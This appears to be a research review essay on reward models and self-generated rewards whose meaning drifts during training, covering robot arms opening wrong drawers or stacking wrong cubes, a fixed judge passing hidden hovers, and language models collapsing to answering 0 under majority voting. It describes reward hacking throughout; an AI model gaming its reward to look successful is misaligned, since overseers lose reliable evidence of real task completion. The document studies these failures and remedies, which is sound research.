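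Rewarding progress solves the problem in this example, since the error for the coin never falls. But if the agent can forget, its predictions for one room may get worse while it explores another, and it can then be rewarded again for the same progress by going back. In the extreme case, it would alternate between two rooms indefinitely and be rewarded for relearning each one. Whether progress indicates new knowledge therefore depends on how well the agent's behaviour maintains what it has already learned.

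### What makes a loop settle

Suppose that some learned quantity, such as the strength of a connection, is a distance e from its best value. A simple description of how e changes from one round of behaviour and learning to the next is

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k) · eₙ + random error

where k is the share of the deviation that the loop corrects. If k is 0.5, the typical deviation levels off at about 1.15 times the size of a single random error. If k is 0, random errors accumulate, and after 100 rounds the typical deviation is ten times the size of one error. If k is negative, deviations feed themselves. At −0.1, they grow more than tenfold in 25 rounds.

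Porr and Wörgötter's newer rule has a positive k as long as the robot keeps meeting disks, because steering too far to one side produces a signal that reduces the steering. Their older rule can have a negative k once the reflex is silent. For the two-wheeled robot, k differs between parts of the same model. Driving straight corrects the sum of a and b at every step but not their difference, which can drift until the robot turns. A loop therefore settles when behaviour keeps exposing errors and the resulting signal reduces them. The convergence condition for repeated retraining similarly requires each round to shrink differences.

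A loop can also settle on the wrong behaviour. The obstacle-avoiding robot can't run into a wall in front of it without triggering a collision sensor, so the absence of a signal reliably means that it is avoiding collisions. The food-seeking robot can miss every disk without triggering any signal. Relying on the absence of a signal is therefore much safer when the learner's task is to avoid something than when it is to find something.

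## Reward models trained alongside the behaviour they judge

A reward model is a learned function that scores any behaviour, so it can provide a signal even when a built-in reflex provides none. Engineers collect samples of behaviour, label how good each one is, and fit a neural network to predict the labels. They then train the policy of a robot or language model to get high scores from the network. The new policy behaves differently from the samples, so the network has to score behaviour it was not trained on. It will overrate some of this behaviour, and further training reinforces whatever scores highest.

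The light-seeking robot, whose frozen estimator guided selection, is a useful analogy. But a reward model usually scores camera images or text from outside the agent, and its designers can often correct it with new labels.

### After the caregiver leaves

Children often keep behaving as their parents taught them when nobody is there to praise them. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models this with a learner on a five-by-five grid. A simulated caregiver gives the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, and each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learner soon stops reaching the square, because moving now brings only penalties.

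Another learner trains a network to predict the caregiver's rewards and uses the predictions as its reward once the caregiver has gone. It keeps reaching the square as often as a learner whose caregiver stays. It can also improve after the caregiver leaves. Learners that had met only one obstacle while the caregiver was present then practised in grids with five obstacles, and did about as well there as learners that still received the caregiver's rewards.

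The researchers then trained the network on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the learner received more internal reward but reached the square less often, because it had learned to move in loops that the network overrated. The network's errors were already there when the caregiver left, but they probably mattered little while the learner was still heading for the square. As it kept learning, it moved towards the states where the errors were large. Like acquired value in the Darwin robots, the internal reward needed contact with the original reward to stay accurate, and that contact ended permanently when the caregiver left.

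Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this setup with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models. People rate a language model's outputs, a reward model learns from the ratings, and the reward model's scores then guide the language model's training.

### Robots that satisfy the reward without doing the task

Robometer is a general-purpose reward model that estimates from video how far a robot has progressed with a task. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) used it to train a robot arm to stack cups. Successes fell from nine in 20 trials to one in 20, even though a person also labelled each training attempt as a success or failure. Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups in the scene were already stacked. Its scores were poor from the start, so this is not mainly a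 case of drift.

A reward model can also do harm while the success rate is rising. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers, then tested the trained policies on a real arm. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded and the percentage that failed by opening the wrong drawer.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
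|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| True task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Two common checks would have missed the problem. Success rose during training, and Robometer seemed accurate because it scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise. When the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time.

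Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises reward r but penalises departures from the original policy π₀, the best policy produces each course of action τ with probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt scored the average for its type and β were 0.5, successes would rise to about 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to about 23 per cent. Both types grow because both outscore the failures that they replace, even though successes score slightly higher.

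By the report's definition, the drawer experiment involves little drift. Training mainly produced more of both high-scoring types. Successes made up 55 per cent of the two types combined before training and 52 per cent afterwards, so a high score meant nearly the same thing throughout.

The meaning changed more in a stacking task. The robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one, and it initially chose by position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position, whichever cube that was. From this, Luo and colleagues predicted before training that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube when it was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts, and the share of stacks that used the right cube fell from about half to less than a third.

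The re-rendered reward in the table removes the specific flaw. After each simulated attempt, the researchers return every object not named in the instruction to its original place, render new images and score them with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer looks like doing nothing. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset the objects during training.

### A fixed judge and a changing mix of failures

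A reward model's verdicts can change in meaning even if they aren't used in training. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm placing a cube in a tray. They trained its controller only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. A fixed vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged each attempt using the view from a low camera in front of the tray.

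Success averaged 66.8 per cent without training and 97.0 per cent with it. In one type of failure, a hover, the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The judge passed 31.1 per cent of hovers without training and 50.0 per cent of the hovers that still occurred with training. The share of hovers below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube, rose from 31.3 to 52.6 per cent with training. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

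This is close to a pure case of semantic drift. The judge, its question and its camera stayed the same, while the robot's behaviour changed the mix of situations in the category "hover". The robot also had no incentive to fool the judge. Guan and colleagues relate their result to performative prediction.

Hovers that passed as successes fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all attempts, because hovers had become rare. The judge was therefore more reliable than before for counting successes, but less reliable for catching the remaining hovers. The evidence comes from one judge, one task and one camera position, with a simple scripted controller. Refitting that controller to all its attempts, good and bad, raised the pass rate for hovers to 41.4 per cent, so more than half of the increase did not depend on selecting successes.

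### Teaching the reward model about failure

Large robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations, so a reward model learns little about failure from them. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues therefore adapted Robometer with four kinds of failure data: failures a person produced by guiding the arm, the policy's own attempts, videos of people failing at the task by hand, and simulated failures. They then trained the robot on three tasks, with 20 test trials for each.

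Average success was 40 per cent with the original Robometer and between 60 and 73.3 per cent with the adapted versions. The hand-guided failures gave the best result. The policy's own failures helped, but this experiment doesn't show that they are better than other realistic failures. The policy's failures were collected before it was trained, so the reward model was not adapted to later changes in its behaviour.

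Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, do update the reward model during training. They call it eVTA₀, after the ventral tegmental area, a brain region involved in processing reward. Its target is

rₜ = P_π(success | everything observed up to time t)

The subscript π means that the correct reward depends on the current policy. Suppose a robot that has grasped a cup then places it correctly 40 per cent of the time. The reward after a grasp should be 0.4. If the robot improves to 80 per cent, the reward should be 0.8, but a frozen model would still give about 0.4.

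The reward model learns from whole attempts, each labelled only at the end as a success or failure. Its target is that label at the last moment of an attempt. At every earlier moment, its target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes when given one more image, so information about the outcome gradually passes back to earlier moments. As the policy improves, the researchers periodically retrain the reward model on new attempts. In real-world tests, this raised success rates by 20 to 26 per cent over the initial policy. In conditions unlike those of earlier training, the gain was 35 to 36 per cent over the initial policy and 15 to 20 per cent over training with the same reward model kept fixed. The comparison with the fixed model is the best evidence here for continued retraining, because it separates the benefit of updating the reward model from the benefit of having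 one.

Other teams train the reward model on difficult examples and then freeze it. For each task, *PAKT* (2026) trained a classifier on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure, including near misses such as a memory module that was not fully inserted, and then froze it. In *USER* (2026), a classifier trained on about 1,600 images guided a robot to insert a peg about as well as human rewards did. A fixed classifier may be enough for inserting a peg because there are fewer ways to look successful at it than at tidying a kitchen.

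A reward model trained on a broader range of failures can still reinforce failure. The training data for *RoboReward* (2026) include successful videos paired with the wrong instructions and videos cut off before the end. Its largest model came much closer to human rewards in real robot training than a strong general-purpose model did. Yet when Luo and colleagues used that model in the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 percentage points and successes by only 5.9. They recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

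Designers can also demand more confidence before counting an attempt as a success. *VLAW* (2026) required a probability of 0.8, which substantially reduced false successes. But in one of Guan and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.995 kept only about a third of the true successes, and the trained robot's final success rate fell from 91.4 to 72.8 per cent. A second camera view was more useful in another test, where it raised final success from 75.6 to 94.0 per cent. The second view gave the judge new evidence, which a stricter threshold does not.

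### Language models that reward their own majority

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described the problem in language models in 2022. Luo and colleagues summarise such findings as showing that training against a learned reward can eventually lower a more trusted measure of quality. More recent studies let the language model supply its own reward.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. This makes sense at first because a model's frequent answers are more likely to be right. At its best, the trained model scored about twice as high as the original on three tests. On two of the three training sets, it roughly equalled the best results of training with the correct answers.

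On DAPO, the third and hardest set, performance peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed as the model's reward rose sharply. The model had started to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example, from a smaller model after 846 steps. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all the other attempts also ended in 0.

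Although the rule "match the majority" never changed, agreement went from indicating that an answer was probably right to indicating only that the model habitually gave it. The light-seeking robot is again only an analogy, because its estimator was fixed, whereas each of the language model's answers is judged against its other answers.

### Why voting works at first

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. This explains the collapse better than it explains the early gains. If half the votes are for a wrong answer, training on that problem should only make things worse.

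Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each update combines hundreds of problems and changes parameters that they all share. Suppose each of 256 problems pushes the model with a strength of 1. The pushes add up to 256 if they all have the same direction, but typically to only 16, the square root of 256, if their directions are unrelated. Correct votes can therefore dominate an update if they push the model in a common direction and the wrong votes don't.

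The researchers tested this by reversing some of the correct rewards. They compared the resulting update with the correct one on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and negative values an opposing one. With 20 per cent of rewards reversed at random, the expected updates still scored about 1. When the reversals instead followed a rule based on answer length, the score fell to 0.29, and with 31 per cent reversed it was −0.13. Majority voting scored about 1. A conventional reward model scored 0.98, slightly but measurably lower, because it favours certain kinds of answer on every problem.

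Robot training shows a similar pattern in some settings. In one of Guan and colleagues' experiments, the judge that selected the training examples often counted a cube left behind the tray as a success. The final success rate was 75.8 per cent, compared with 92.8 per cent when the researchers spread the same number of errors at random among failures and successes. The difference between the two kinds of error was clear in only four of eight settings.

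Wilson and colleagues' account also suggests why collapse comes later. Answering 0 to everything is an error that all problems share, so every vote for it pushes the model the same way. They report results only up to step 20, which is too early to show this, but over nine steps the errors of successive updates already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They also caution that Qwen models, which both they and Shafayat and colleagues trained, can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the early gain may therefore have little to do with voting.

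### How the remedies compare

In Shafayat and colleagues' study, penalising the policy for moving away from the original model did not prevent the collapse, but the penalty was small and a stronger one might have delayed it. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the original policy at every stage that Luo and colleagues checked, so gentler training only slowed the increase. Limiting how far the policy moves is most useful when the reward is good near the starting point and someone can tell when to stop.

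A few outside labels can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that correct answers to 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to identify a point close to peak performance on their other tests too. The labels measure success independently of the reward but do not improve the reward itself.

Refitting the reward model on current behaviour can correct it if the new labels come from outside the system. Wu and colleagues use the actual outcome of each robot attempt as the label. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a controlled study that repeatedly retrained reward models with updated feedback. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round, but so did the performance gains. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, but policies that continued from a later point often failed to recover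 from early over-optimisation. Correcting the reward therefore does not necessarily undo what the policy has already learned.

Majority voting also updates its labels at every step, but it takes them from the policy itself. Shafayat and colleagues made training much more stable, with about the same performance, by taking all the votes from the original model in advance. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model delivered far less of the correct update than current votes did. The two results are compatible if frozen labels are safer over long runs and current ones are more informative over short runs, but neither study tests this directly. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checked answers against those to a rephrased version of the same question. Voting accuracy then remained stable in three models where it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. A model that answered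 0 to every question would still pass this check, so the method must work by making that habit harder to develop.

Rewards based on checkable outcomes did best where researchers compared them directly with a learned or self-generated reward. In Wilson and colleagues' longest comparison, the majority answer was right on 74.7 per cent of test problems before training, 77.2 per cent after training on votes and 84.5 per cent after training on correct answers. In the drawer task, rewarding true completion raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. However, attempts that opened the other drawer at all, including successful ones, rose by about 5 points. Even an accurate check doesn't guard against behaviour it doesn't measure, and the completion reward measured only whether the right drawer was open.

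### Revising the whole reward system

Stories and roleplay have no correct answer to check against, so language models usually score them by a rubric, a list of criteria such as originality and clear prose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that the reward also depends on how a model turns the criteria into scores and how a formula combines those scores. Their system can revise the criteria, the scoring method and the formula during training.

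Every five training steps, a designer program based on the language model GPT-5.4 examines recent responses and their scores. It identifies a weakness and proposes several changes to the reward, such as a stricter criterion or a penalty for invented facts. The system then scores the same recent responses with the current reward and each proposed version, and adopts a new version only if it appears to fix the weakness without spoiling other scores.

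The main results are for a model with 4 billion parameters. Quality is the average score from three other language models.

| Reward system | Writing quality | Roleplay quality | Reward hacking in writing (%) | Reward hacking in roleplay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8 | 7.4 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
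| Final EvoRS reward, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 | – | – |

The last row is the most informative about drift. EvoRS's final reward worked much less well for roleplay when the researchers used it from the start of training, though the difference was small for writing. A good reward for a late policy is apparently not always a good one for an early policy, so a designer could not have avoided the revisions just by writing the final version first.

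The system accepts a revised reward only if it runs without errors and none of six diagnostic measures, including bias and the risk of reward hacking, worsens by 0.05 or more. Its scores must also stay spread out enough, because responses that all score the same provide no training signal. An optional review by a language model can add another condition. In one accepted revision, the designer found formulaic writing and tightened three criteria. The system compared the old and new rewards on 48 recent responses.

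None of these conditions requires a person to confirm that higher-scoring responses are better. The spread of scores shows that a reward distinguishes between responses, but not that better responses score higher. GPT-5.4 does not change with the policy, so it is a more stable judge than a majority vote. But the meaning of its approval could still drift if the policy learned a style that GPT-5.4 overrates. This is a practical version of Rohde and Di Paolo's objection to master value systems.

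Li and colleagues provide some independent evidence. The designer could not see the categories used to detect reward hacking, and the three language models that scored final quality did not help choose revisions. Removing the option to reject all proposed changes lowered roleplay quality by 1.8 points and writing quality by 0.2, so the checks seem to help. But the final judges are language models, like the designer, and may miss some of the same problems.

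The main runs were also fairly short, at 120 steps of 128 responses each, or about 15,000 responses in all. By comparison, Shafayat and colleagues' model had produced more than 200,000 answers by step 400, around when its performance on the hardest problems peaked.
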